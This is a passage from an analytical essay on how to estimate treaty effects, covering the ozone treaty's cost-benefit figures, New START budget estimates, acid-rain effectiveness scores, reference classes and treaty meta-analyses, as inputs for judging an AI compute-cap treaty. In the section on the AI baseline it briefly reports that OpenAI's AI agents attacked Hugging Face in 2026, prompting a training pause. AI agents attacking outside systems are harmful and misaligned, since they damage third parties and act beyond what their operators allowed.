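Avoided deaths account for most of the benefits in the American totals. For nonfatal cancers, the EPA counted the cost of treatment but not pain and suffering. For cataracts it counted both, yet the 4.1 to 19.2 million avoided cases were valued at only $1 billion to $3 billion at present value, or about $150 to $250 each. Larger harvests added at most $27.7 billion and larger fish catches at most $6.7 billion, based on a few studies of soybeans and anchovies. Halving the EPA's value of a statistical life would therefore nearly halve the estimated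 benefit of the whole treaty. Sunstein's global table depends less on that value, because avoided deaths make up 29 per cent of its benefits, other avoided illness 30 per cent, and fisheries, farming and materials the remaining 41 per cent.

Moore also assumed that people would not change their behaviour. If Americans had responded to stronger sunlight by covering up or staying indoors, fewer would have died without the treaty, so its benefit would have been smaller, although having to stay indoors is also a harm.

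People who quote the ratio of 100 often leave out a second calculation in Moore's memo. Cutting CFC use by a further 30 per cent would save another 78,700 lives, worth $106 billion. That is about a twelfth of what the freeze and first cut would achieve, and Moore accepted that the ratio for this step was much smaller. The first restrictions on a growing pollutant prevent most of the damage, so a treaty can have a high average ratio even if its last restriction adds little value.

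The EPA's later estimates drew fiercer criticism. *EPA's $32 Trillion Negligible Risk*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market advocacy group, attacks the agency's estimate of $8 trillion to $32 trillion in benefits from its ozone rules. It objects that nobody had measured the predicted long-term rise in ultraviolet light. This is a weak objection to the treaty, which was meant to prevent that rise, but a better objection to calling the benefit a measurement. The width of the range, whose top is four times its bottom, is another reason not to call it one.

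### Benefits that arrive in 50 years

Most of the cost of replacing CFCs fell on companies and their customers early on, and most of the avoided cancers lie decades later. To compare the two, economists convert future sums to a present value. If *r* is the yearly discount rate and *t* is the number of years until the benefit arrives, then

present value = future value / (1 + *r*)^*t*

The usual reasons for discounting money are that a dollar invested today will grow and that people in the future will probably be richer. The next table gives the present value of a benefit worth $100 when it arrives.

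| Discount rate | Arrives in 50 years | Arrives in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $60.80 | $36.97 |
| 2% | $37.15 | $13.80 |
| 3% | $22.81 | $5.20 |
| 5% | $8.72 | $0.76 |
| 7% | $3.39 | $0.12 |

If the value of a statistical life is $6.1 million, preventing a death in 50 years is worth about $2.3 million today at a discount rate of 2 per cent and about $207,000 at 7 per cent. The benefit-cost ratio changes just as much, because discounting hardly affects the early costs. A treaty that costs $20 billion now and prevents $1,000 billion of harm in 50 years has a ratio of 18.6 at 2 per cent and 1.7 at 7 per cent.

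Economists cannot settle the discount rate by looking up an interest rate, because part of the disagreement is moral. Kaplow, an American legal scholar, notes that a range of writers, including the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, opposed any discounting of well-being, most often on the grounds that it fails to treat people equally. On their view, a death from skin cancer in 2090 is as bad as one in 1990. Someone who accepts this can still discount the money spent on refrigerators. But the value of a statistical life is a sum of money that represents a person's survival, so it isn't obvious whether it should be discounted too.

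In *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, DeCanio (2003) found that economic arguments played a significant part in the administration's decision to lead the effort to protect the ozone layer. Sunstein, drawing on this work, notes that officials used a fairly low discount rate, which could be read as a degree of altruism towards future generations, though only of Americans. A ratio calculated this way includes an ethical judgement that readers cannot see from the figure alone.

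The EPA valued action by the United States alone at $1,373 billion, or 38 per cent of the benefit of the full treaty, even though 49 per cent of the ozone layer would still have been lost by 2100, against 50 per cent with no controls. Discounting may also explain this high value. Acting alone would have delayed the damage (in 2050 the loss would have been 10.4 per cent instead of 15.7), and delay is worth a great deal in a calculation that gives more weight to earlier years and counts few people born after 2075.

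The conclusion that the ozone treaty was worth its cost still holds. Raising the discount rate from 2 to 7 per cent divides the value of a benefit 50 years away by about eleven, which would still leave a benefit-cost ratio of 170 above 15. The EPA found that benefits far exceeded costs under virtually every assumption it tried. That was enough for a government deciding whether to sign, but an analyst who wants to use the ratio as a prior needs its actual size, which could easily have been ten times smaller under different assumptions.

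### What the arms-control figures count

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Congressional Budget Office considered three higher limits, taken from earlier treaties, and two ways of reaching each. The cheaper way was to load more warheads onto existing missiles. The more flexible way was to buy more missiles, submarines and bombers and keep roughly the current number of warheads on each.

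Reaching the 2002 Moscow Treaty's limits of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads would cost nothing extra, because the planned forces were already at that level under the treaty's counting rules. Reaching the START II level of at least 3,000 warheads would have a one-off cost of about $100 million by the first method and $114 billion to $172 billion by the second. For the 6,000 warheads of START I, the one-off cost would be $88 billion to $149 billion by the first method and $410 billion to $439 billion by the second.

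One arsenal can cost more than a thousand times as much as another with about the same number of warheads. Estimating the dollars saved by forgoing warheads therefore requires knowing how the government planned to carry them.

The office's totals exclude the development of new weapons, any new bases, and the Department of Energy's spending on new warheads. They also exclude other steps the United States might take without a treaty, such as expanding its missile defences or spending more on intelligence to replace what inspectors used to learn. The office said the true costs would probably be higher, in some cases considerably. The totals also leave out Russia's spending, although a treaty that prevents an arms race saves both sides money.

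The bigger difficulty is that these are the costs of things the United States might have done. The office did not estimate how likely any of them was, and it noted that the country could leave its plans unchanged and spend nothing more. Suppose the only alternatives were no change and the expansion costing $410 billion. The treaty's expected saving would be $41 billion if the expansion had a one in ten chance of happening without the treaty, and $205 billion if it had a one in two chance.

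The Arms Control Association's *CBO Report Strengthens Case for New START Extension* treats the estimated extra spending as a strong reason to keep the treaty, though it also says the spending would occur only if the United States chose a larger arsenal.

The treaty was due to end in February 2021 but could be extended once, by up to five years. It ended in February 2026, and a notice added to the Federation of American Scientists' *CBO Study Presents Options For A More Affordable Nuclear Modernization Plan* (2017) describes this as the first time since 1972 without a treaty cap on strategic nuclear weapons. Dating it from 1972 somewhat overstates how long the caps had been continuous, since SALT II never entered into force and the Congressional Budget Office counted continuous coverage only from START I. The right to make up to 18 inspections a year and the duty to exchange data on each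 side's forces ended along with the limits.

The lapse made the budget office's hypothetical real, but the estimate can't be checked quickly. The United States could load spare warheads onto existing missiles fairly soon. The office says extra missiles, submarines and bombers would probably not be available before the late 2030s or early 2040s, when most of the cost would come.

Even in the 2040s the effect could be hard to detect. While the treaty was still in force, the Congressional Budget Office (2025) put planned spending on nuclear forces from 2025 to 2034 at about $817 billion, and thought that cost overruns might add another $129 billion. That allowance for ordinary overruns is larger than the low estimate of the cost of building up to the START II level.

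### The missing value of a lower risk of war

Governments limited nuclear weapons mainly to make nuclear war less likely, rather than to save money, and the budget figures leave out that benefit. An ozone valuation done the same way would leave out the deaths prevented and count only what the government saved on hospital bills.

In principle, an analyst could value the missing benefit by multiplying the harm a nuclear war would do by the reduction in its probability. Suppose a war would do $100 trillion of damage, a figure invented for illustration. A treaty that lowers the yearly chance of war by a tenth of a percentage point would then be worth $100 billion a year, and one that lowers it by a thousandth of a percentage point would be worth $1 billion a year. The running costs that New START might have saved, at most $28 billion a year, would be a minor part of the total benefit in the first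 case and nearly all of it in the second.

There is no agreed way to tell these cases apart. Ozone researchers could study the link between cause and harm in living people. According to Sunstein, scientists had suggested as early as 1971 that losing 1 per cent of the ozone layer would cause 7,000 more skin cancers a year. That figure may have been rough, but doctors could improve on it because they see skin cancer every day. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, so researchers cannot compare the rate of nuclear war at 6,000 warheads with the rate at 1,550.

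People can disagree even about whether New START raised or lowered the risk of war. Supporters valued its inspections and data exchanges, and the Congressional Budget Office warned that without them each side would grow less certain about the other's forces. Opponents, whose case the office also summarised, replied that the treaty left out Russia's shorter-range weapons and some of its new systems. Someone who thinks a partial limit only shifts the competition elsewhere could conclude that the treaty had no effect on the risk of war, or increased it.

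Both sets of figures are in dollars, but they measure different things. The ozone figures mainly value the harm that the treaty was meant to prevent, such as lost lives. The arms-control figures value a side effect on spending, for example on submarines, and put no price on the main benefit. The table therefore doesn't show that the ozone treaty did eight times as much good as New START, even though $3,575 billion is about eight times $439 billion.

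### Where to put the savings

A treaty's benefit-cost ratio also depends on whether analysts count savings as a benefit or as a reduction in costs. Suppose a treaty costs 20, yields health benefits worth 90 and saves 10 in government spending. Adding the saving to the benefits gives a ratio of (90 + 10) / 20, or 5. Subtracting it from the costs gives 90 / (20 − 10), or 9. Neither calculation is mistaken, and the net benefit is 80 either way (100 − 20 or 90 − 10).

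The choice matters most where savings are large compared with costs, as they could be in arms control. If the saving in the example were 30 instead of 10, the first analyst would get a ratio of 6, but the second would divide 90 by −10 and get −9, even though the larger saving makes the treaty more attractive. The second method would also give a meaningless negative ratio for a verification system that costs little and saves a government hundreds of billions on new weapons.

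Payments from one group to another raise the same question. When CFCs became scarce, customers paid more for products that contained them, and part of the extra money went to other people in the economy. The EPA left these transfers out of its costs and counted only the extra resources needed to supply the same goods. Suppose that 10 passed from customers to producers in the first example. If an analyst entered it as a cost to customers and a benefit to producers, the benefit-cost ratio would be 110 / 30, or about 3.7, instead of 5, but the net benefit would still be 80.

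Net benefit is the safer figure for this reason, but unlike the ratio of benefits to costs, it depends on a country's size. The United States gained $3,554 billion from the ozone treaty. A country with a tenth of its population and the same risks and costs per person would have gained about $355 billion, with the same ratio of 170.

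## How much of the outcome the treaty caused

The ozone valuations all depend on an estimate of what would have happened without the treaty. The EPA assumed that CFC use would have kept growing until 2050. If governments, companies and shoppers would have given up the chemicals anyway, the treaty caused only part of the benefit, and perhaps a small part.

Comparing pollution before and after a treaty does not show how much of the change the treaty caused. Helm and Sprinz (2000), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, studied acid rain in Europe, where emissions could have fallen without any agreement because public concern was growing, the technology for cutting pollution was improving, and the economies of Eastern Europe collapsed.

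### A score for effectiveness

Helm and Sprinz proposed a score for how far a regime moves the outcome from the no-treaty level towards the best level available. For emissions it is

score = (no-treaty level − actual level) / (no-treaty level − collective optimum)

The collective optimum is the level of pollution that minimises the total cost to all countries, counting both the damage from pollution and the expense of reducing it. A regime that changes nothing scores 0, and one that reaches the optimum scores 1.

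Suppose emissions are 40 under a treaty, would have been 100 without it, and would be 20 at the optimum. The score is (100 − 40) / (100 − 20), or 0.75. If the baseline without a treaty was actually 60, the score is (60 − 40) / (60 − 20), or 0.5. The reduction caused by the treaty falls by two-thirds, from 60 to 20, but the score falls by only a third, because a lower baseline also shrinks the reduction that a perfect treaty would achieve. Someone who saw only the two scores would underestimate how much the treaty's estimated effect depends on the baseline.

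Research teams in ten European countries asked senior experts from government, environmental groups and universities what would have happened without the acid rain agreements. Helm and Sprinz averaged the answers with those of one long-standing specialist, who covered the remaining countries alone. The resulting baseline for sulphur dioxide was a 41 per cent cut in emissions between 1980 and 1993. The actual cut was 49 per cent and the optimum was 62 per cent. By this estimate, the agreements achieved 8 of a possible 21 percentage points, a score of 0.39 (0.38 from the rounded figures). In a before-and-after comparison, all 49 points would count as the agreements' effect, about six times as much.

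The optimum is uncertain too. Helm and Sprinz assumed that damage rises with the square of the excess pollution. If damage instead rises linearly, which they thought less realistic, the sulphur score falls to 0.24. The score for nitrogen oxides, for which they had only the one specialist's estimates, falls from 0.31 to 0.11.

The political scientist Oran Young, who studies environmental regimes, criticised scores of this kind because both ends of the scale, the no-treaty level and the collective optimum, are hypothetical. A figure such as 0.39 can therefore look more precise than the judgements behind it. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2003), in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, defended the approach, partly because analysts can easily calculate how sensitive a score is. But Helm and Sprinz calculated the sensitivity to errors in the actual cut, which people can at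 least measure. Errors in the baseline are a bigger concern, since with the optimum held at 62, a baseline of 45 instead of 41 would lower the sulphur score to 0.24.

Young was open to quantitative research. *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, which he wrote with Breitmeier and Underdal, compared two large quantitative projects and concluded that regimes clearly do make a difference. That claim is much weaker than a score to two decimal places, and probably safer.

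### Cuts that countries might have made anyway

The 1985 treaty on sulphur required its parties to cut emissions by 30 per cent. According to the experts' baseline, Europe as a whole would have cut emissions by more than that without the treaty. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* that this pattern is common, and that states comply with most treaties largely because most treaties require little beyond what the parties would have done anyway. A high rate of compliance is therefore poor evidence that a treaty had a large effect.

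Some economists suspected the same of the Montreal Protocol. A country benefits from a thicker ozone layer whether or not it gives up CFCs, so it has a reason to leave the cuts to others. In the models of Scott Barrett and others, a treaty attracts many members only when cutting pollution costs little compared with each country's own benefit, and then most countries would cut without a treaty. Barrett concluded in 1994 that the ozone treaty "may not have increased global net benefits substantially".

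Countries and consumers had begun to act on their own. Sunstein reports that Americans cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half before any treaty existed. The United States banned non-essential aerosols in 1978, followed by Canada, Norway and Sweden, and in 1980 the European Community promised to limit its production capacity.

Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, tested Barrett's idea on the cuts that countries made in the late 1980s. The theory predicts that if each government weighs only its own costs and benefits and takes other countries' emissions as given, which economists call Nash behaviour, cuts in emissions will rise almost linearly with national income. The data fitted this prediction after they allowed for other differences, such as political freedom. They also noted that countries that had not ratified the treaty cut their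 emissions by an average of 41 per cent between 1986 and 1989.

Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, attributed the same cuts to the treaty. A developing country could postpone its obligations for ten years, and later claim money towards their cost, only if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person. Swanson and Mason argued that poorer countries cut early to qualify, and delayed ratifying while they bargained over the money. If so, the treaty changed the behaviour of states that had not yet joined it. The argument applies only to countries that would otherwise have exceeded the limit.

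Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, found a more basic problem with Murdoch and Sandler's emissions data, much of which consisted of estimates that filled gaps in the record. These estimates overstated the cuts, and the method used to produce them appears to have created a false link between income and cuts. When Wagner repeated the test with figures countries had reported to the United Nations, the straight-line relationship disappeared. Murdoch and Sandler replied, in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, that their data were what policymakers had responded to at the time. They also doubted the United Nations figures for some large producers, because changes in stocks of the chemicals could distort them.

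Their reply may be enough to defend the test of how governments made decisions. It helps less in estimating the treaty's effect, which depends on what countries actually emitted, regardless of what officials believed.

### Choosing a baseline for CFCs

An analyst could also build a baseline by extending the pre-treaty trend, but that trend changed direction. Global production of the two main CFCs fell by an average of 3.5 per cent a year from 1974 to 1982, then grew by 6.2 per cent a year from 1983 to 1987 (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2003, *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*). If production started at 100, ten years of the earlier trend would reduce it to 70, while ten years of the later trend would raise it to about 182.

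The 1983–1987 trend is the more recent one, but Auffhammer and colleagues found signs that the coming treaty had itself pushed production up. The treaty's limits were percentages of 1986 levels, so producers who expected them had a reason to expand first. Auffhammer and colleagues estimated that this strategic behaviour added about 200,000 tons in the years just before the treaty, roughly 1 per cent of all the CFCs ever made. The estimate comes from a simple model with two players, the United States and everyone else, and part of the increase may have come from European companies taking over markets that American companies had lost. If the estimate is even roughly right, though, anyone who projects the 1983–1987 trend forward will credit the treaty with stopping some growth that the treaty had caused.

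Swanson and Mason predicted CFC production from income instead of time. Using data on 29 countries from 1976 to 1988, they estimated that production per person rises as a country grows richer, up to an income of about $16,000 in 1986 dollars, and then falls. The average income in their sample was about $7,400, so most countries were still well below the income at which production peaks. They projected that production would have tripled over fifty years without the treaty.

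This evidence against the view that countries would have solved the problem alone is not very strong. The turning point lies near the top of the sample's income range, where there is little data, and the term in the equation that produces it is not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The method also assumes that governments would have kept behaving as they did before 1989. Scientists firmly linked the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica to CFCs only in March 1988, and governments would probably have done more once they knew this, even without a treaty.

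*What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (Newman et al., 2009) simulates a world in which CFC production grows by 3 per cent a year. By 2065, that world has lost 67 per cent of the ozone it had in 1980. The simulation is good evidence of how much harm a given quantity of CFCs would do, but not that anyone would have produced that quantity, because the 3 per cent growth is an assumption of the model. Governments facing damage on that scale would surely have acted before 2065, even without the treaty.

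### How the treaty changed incentives

The Montreal Protocol gave countries and companies new reasons to act. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined and threatened to ban imports of goods those countries made with CFCs. As more countries joined, a country that stayed out would lose more of its customers and suppliers. This made free riding, which in Barrett's theory keeps large agreements weak, less attractive.

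Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested whether the Montreal Protocol increased research on substitutes for CFCs. Many people, including Sunstein, have said that companies already had substitutes during the talks. Dugoua listed the 14 molecules that experts considered the best candidates and counted how often American patents mentioned them, then did the same for other industrial chemicals with similar uses but no connection with ozone. Few patents mentioned the substitutes before 1987. Afterwards, mentions rose by 400 per cent relative to the comparison group, or by about 135 per cent when she used a different statistical method to construct that group.

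She also considered whether companies had been hiding a breakthrough until the treaty made it worth patenting. In that case, patents should have jumped immediately after 1987, but they climbed gradually. Consumer pressure does not seem to explain the rise either, since patents grew about as much for molecules that do not appear in consumer products.

Patents are only indirectly related to skin cancers, and Dugoua's comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the treaty from that of the discovery about the Antarctic hole six months later. But her results suggest a way to reconcile the economists' findings. The cuts agreed in 1987 may have been close to what countries would have made on their own. By forcing companies to look for substitutes, the treaty lowered the expected cost of further cuts, and in the early 1990s governments agreed to a complete phase-out. On this account, the treaty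 caused little of the early reduction and much more of the later one, so no single percentage describes its effect.

### Treaties that screen and treaties that constrain

Treaty members often behave better than non-members, but this can also mislead, because the states that join may be those that would have complied anyway. Suppose 90 of 100 states have no interest in nuclear weapons and join a treaty banning them. The other ten want the weapons and stay out, and five of them build a bomb. The treaty has prevented nothing, even though half the non-members have the bomb and no member does.

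Jana von Stein (2005) drew attention to this selection effect in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* She studied an International Monetary Fund (IMF) rule under which states promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international trade. States that had made the promise restricted payments much less often than other states, but most of this apparent effect disappeared once she accounted for the conditions that made states willing to promise. The rule mainly screened for states already inclined to comply and did little to constrain the unwilling. Screening can still be useful, for instance to a bank deciding where to lend, but it doesn't reduce the harm a treaty is meant to prevent.

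Selection is a concern with the NPT because a government with no plans for a bomb gives up little by joining. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tried to correct for this by using states' records of joining other treaties to estimate how willing each was to accept such commitments. After adjusting for that willingness, they found that states that had ratified the NPT were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a count of nuclear powers, although a state's general willingness to join treaties may not capture its government's private view of the bomb. American security guarantees also kept some allies from building one, and it is hard to say how much of that restraint the treaty caused.

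### When almost every country joins

The 2003 tobacco convention poses the opposite problem, because 181 countries have ratified it and few remain for comparison. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) therefore compares cigarette consumption before and after the convention. It uses figures from 1970 to 2015 for 71 countries, which account for over 95 per cent of the cigarettes smoked worldwide.

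Hoffman and colleagues used two quasi-experimental methods, which test for an effect without random assignment. They first tested whether the yearly change in consumption per adult broke from its earlier trend after 2003. They then used each country's economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development to predict how much its people would have smoked if those factors had kept their earlier relationship to smoking. Smoking had been declining worldwide for years, and neither method showed that the decline sped up. The result was the same when they dated the treaty from the start of negotiations in 1999 or from the year it became binding in each country.

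The convention may still have had an effect. In 2008 the average adult smoked 150 more cigarettes than the model predicted, but only a gap of 364 or more would have fallen outside the model's 95 per cent range. The comparison could therefore have missed a treaty effect of 300 fewer cigarettes per adult per year. The world average also combines opposite results. By 2013 adults in rich countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted, while adults in poorer countries were smoking over 500 more.

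Hoffman and colleagues suggest that tobacco companies may have moved their marketing to countries with weaker rules. If they did, the treaty helped some countries at the expense of others, and researchers who studied only rich countries would have concluded that it succeeded. Hoffman and colleagues also point out that national policies such as smoking and advertising bans work when governments carry them out. The treaty recommended such policies but had no mechanism to enforce them.

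Quasi-experiments like this are rare. Hoffman and colleagues cite a systematic review of quantitative research on the effects of international law that found only one earlier quasi-experiment, on tax treaties and foreign investment. So for most treaties, the effect sizes an analyst might borrow come from weaker study designs.

### The baseline for AI

The effect of an AI treaty has to be estimated against a forecast of what would happen without one, and people already disagree about that forecast. Someone who expects developers to build ever more powerful systems as fast as they can will predict great harm without a treaty, and so a larger effect from a treaty that works than someone who expects companies to slow down when they see danger.

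In 2026, two AI companies paused some of their training although no treaty required them to. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. A baseline that assumes companies would show no restraint without a treaty is therefore too pessimistic.

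These pauses were short, however, and each company decided what to stop and when to start again. OpenAI, for example, paused more training in September and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. A company that pauses alone for long bears the whole loss from falling behind its competitors, but shares the gain in safety with everyone. Helm and Sprinz built the same incentive into their no-treaty baseline for acid rain, in which each country ignores the damage its pollution does abroad. Voluntary pauses are therefore unlikely to provide as much restraint as the companies would choose together.

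The earlier figures show how much this disagreement affects the estimate of a treaty's effect. Suppose a compute cap would reduce an index of harm to 40. The cap prevents 60 units of harm if the index would otherwise have been 100, but only 20 if voluntary restraint would have lowered it to 60. A pause of a few weeks hardly justifies using the lower baseline. That baseline might become plausible if companies stopped for a year whenever they found a serious danger.

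The pauses also don't show exactly what developers would do if there were no prospect of a treaty. Companies that expect regulation may restrain themselves in the hope of avoiding it. They may also expand early, as CFC producers seem to have done, especially if they expect a cap to start from the amount of computing power each already has. The developers that pause voluntarily are probably among the most willing to accept a treaty, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what the least willing would do without one.

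## Which past agreements belong in the comparison

An analyst would have to decide which past treaties to compare with a compute cap even if researchers knew exactly how much each one had achieved. The cap would be a security agreement between rival powers, but it would also limit an industrial activity, as pollution treaties do, and restrict trade in chips. These kinds of treaties have very different records, so the choice among them largely determines the prior.

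### The reference-class problem

Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Alan Hájek explained in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that it arises whenever someone wants the probability of a single event. The event belongs to many classes, its probability can depend on which class is used, and the frequencies do not show which one to choose.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 per cent of security treaties achieve their aims and that 70 per cent of treaties with penalties for cheating do. A compute cap with penalties belongs to both classes. If S stands for success,

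P(S | security treaty) = 0.2

P(S | treaty with penalties) = 0.7

Both statements can be true, because each gives the probability of success for a different description of the treaty. The minister wants a single probability for this treaty, which neither statement provides.

One remedy is to look only at security treaties that have penalties, though each added requirement leaves fewer treaties to compare. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended something similar, using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. If the analyst also requires that private companies make the technology and that both the United States and China have joined, the class is probably empty. The analyst has to stop adding requirements before then, and Reichenbach's rule doesn't determine which ones to leave out.

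Hájek conceded that a purely personal probability avoids the problem of choosing comparison cases, but only because it places almost no limit on what anyone may believe. An analyst can feel 40 per cent confident that a compute cap would work, but if a minister asks what supports that number, the analyst has to say which past cases count.

### How forecasters argue about it

AI researchers were arguing about the same difficulty by 2010. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepted that past cases are a good guide when the new one closely resembles them, as when students predict how long their work will take. He objected to people who name a reference class and then refuse to discuss how the new case differs from it. An enthusiast for AI treaties could cite the Montreal Protocol in this way, and a sceptic could cite the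 Biological Weapons Convention, without either giving the other a reason to change their mind.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, complained in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that the term "outside view" had come to cover too many methods, including extrapolating trends, deferring to experts and drawing analogies. Evidence that one method works is not evidence that the others do, so he suggested that people name the method they are using. Someone who forecasts the effect of an AI treaty from the ozone treaty alone is drawing an analogy, and can't cite Flyvbjerg's work as support, because that work used the distribution of outcomes across many projects.

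Reference classes have experimental support. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, gave some of the volunteers in a forecasting tournament on world events a short course that taught them to look for comparison classes, among other habits. Over four years, the trained forecasters' accuracy scores were 6 to 11 per cent better than those of untrained ones. The gain is modest, and the other habits may account for some of it. Tournament forecasters also find out fairly soon whether they were right, which helps them learn which classes to trust, and nobody has had that feedback on AI treaties.

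A forecaster can combine several classes instead of picking one. Guest's weighted average of five classes made his forecast less dependent on any one of them, but choosing the weights still requires judging how relevant each class is.

### A precedent from global health

The closest precedent for the minister's problem comes from global health. By 2015 people had proposed treaties on alcohol, obesity, antibiotic resistance and fake medicines, among other things, but there were few existing health treaties from which to estimate their effects. In *Assessing the Expected Impact of Global Health Treaties* (2015), Steven Hoffman and John-Arne Røttingen therefore collected 90 quantitative evaluations of treaties on trade, finance, human rights, conflict and the environment. They concluded that treaties consistently succeeded in economic matters and consistently failed to bring social progress.

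Hoffman and Røttingen used this record to draw lessons about treaty design rather than to calculate a percentage for health treaties. They asked why economic treaties did better and arrived at three conditions for success, which *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* summarises. Governments need incentives that fit their own interests, institutions have to promote compliance or penalise breaches, and well-resourced groups have to press for the treaty to take effect.

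*International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016) lists four tests that Hoffman, Røttingen and Frenk set for a proposed treaty. The problem must have a significant cross-border dimension, the goal must justify the coercion that a treaty involves, there must be a reasonable likelihood of benefit, and a treaty must be the best available way to commit states. The three researchers applied these tests to nine proposals for health treaties and found that none fully passed. They suggested that improving existing agreements might be more productive.

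Only the test of likely benefit draws directly on the record of past treaties. A compute cap would easily pass the cross-border test if AI built in one country can harm people in another. Whether its goal justifies coercion depends on how dangerous AI is, and whether a treaty is the best instrument depends on what national laws or export controls could achieve instead. Two analysts who use the same past agreements for comparison could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the treaty.

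The class was also rough. The review of 90 evaluations was not based on a systematic search, and Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues planned a larger one to replace it. They expected treaties adopted for national security or the economy to do better than those adopted for social or environmental aims. That would have put an AI treaty presented as a security measure in the promising class, but the larger review later put security treaties in the unpromising one.

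### What 224 evaluations found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) searched 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations. It combined the results of 82 of these, which contained 199 estimates of the effects of 53 treaties. The abstract calls the 82 the higher-quality studies, but co-author Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus, in *Do International Treaties Work?*, that they were the ones that reported their results in enough detail. These descriptions are not quite equivalent, because a poorly designed study can report its results fully.

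Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. The combined results for environmental, human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security treaties showed no significant effect in the intended direction.

A review of this kind offers a possible way out of the reference-class problem. Instead of choosing one class, researchers can estimate how much each feature of a treaty contributes, a method called meta-regression. In simplified form,

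expected effect = *a* + *b* × (trade or finance) + *c* × (enforcement) + *d* × (number of countries negotiating)

The first two brackets are 1 if the treaty has the feature and 0 if it does not. With reliable values for *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, an analyst could enter the features of a compute cap and get a prior. Estimating those values reliably requires enough treaties with each combination of features, and the counts in Down To Earth's *More harm than good* indicate that there are too few.

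| Policy area | Treaties | Treaties with enforcement | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Intended effects |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No significant intended effect |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 | No significant intended effect |

Among the 33 treaties outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature associated with better results. But only two of them had it, and both were environmental. Anything else that set those two apart, such as their members or the cost of compliance, could explain the difference. No security treaty in the pool had enforcement, so applying the finding to a compute cap means assuming that enforcement works the same way for weapons as for pollution.

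What counts as enforcement is also debatable. Poirier's definition covers any specific sanction or consequence that a court, committee or other legal authority can impose. Down To Earth lists the European Convention on Human Rights among the treaties with negative results, so the convention is presumably one of the 28 classed as lacking enforcement. But it has a court that can order governments to pay compensation. Hoffman and colleagues may have treated the court as a complaint mechanism, which they counted separately. If they had classed it as enforcement, there would have been three enforced treaties outside trade instead of two, and one of the three would have had a negative result.

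Trade treaties did well with or without enforcement, according to Poirier. One possible reason is that lowering a tariff often benefits a country's own exporters and consumers, so its government has less reason to cheat. A compute cap, by contrast, would require countries to give something up. The fact that it would regulate a traded product is, on its own, a weak reason to group it with trade treaties.

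### Where the review and the AI literature disagree

Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, that complaint, oversight and transparency mechanisms were not associated with better results. Wasil and colleagues, by contrast, concluded from agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons that an AI agreement would need strong verification. Both could be right. Detecting cheating may change little unless somebody acts on it. States may also demand the most oversight where they expect the most cheating, which would make oversight look less useful than it is.

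A bigger reason for the disagreement may be that the two literatures cover different treaties. Poirier and Hoffman say that the review included only treaties involving more than two countries. That excludes SALT, START I, New START and the original US-Soviet INF Treaty. The review's result for security treaties therefore does not measure the effects of arms control agreements between the two superpowers.

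Their absence matters because smaller negotiating forums were associated with larger effects. Poirier contrasted treaties among hundreds of countries with those among fewer than five or so. A cap negotiated by the United States and China alone would be at the small end of that range, where effects were larger. But forum size is hard to separate from subject. Treaties from economic organisations such as the OECD and the World Trade Organization had measurable effects and those from United Nations agencies did not, but the first group presumably consists mostly of trade and finance treaties.

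A treaty's apparent effect also depends on when it is measured. Hoffman reported in *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, on the Democracy Without Borders website, that studies found much smaller effects from ratification than from signing, and none from entry into force. He and his colleagues take this as a sign that treaties work mainly through the attention and social pressure around negotiations. One study of the Convention Against Torture, for instance, found that states were less likely to torture a year after signing, while another found that the treaty made torture more likely. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards while facing few consequences if they break them.

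### How to average child labour and trade

The 53 treaties aimed at very different things, such as lower emissions, less child labour and more trade. To combine them, Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues planned to divide each effect by how much the outcome varied:

standardised mean difference = difference in average outcome / standard deviation of the outcome

The standard deviation measures how widely countries differ. As a rule of thumb, researchers call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. A treaty that cuts emissions by 10 units per person therefore has a small effect (0.2) if the standard deviation among countries is 50, but a large one (0.8) if it is 12.5. A minister who heard only that a treaty had a "large effect" would not know how much pollution it had prevented.

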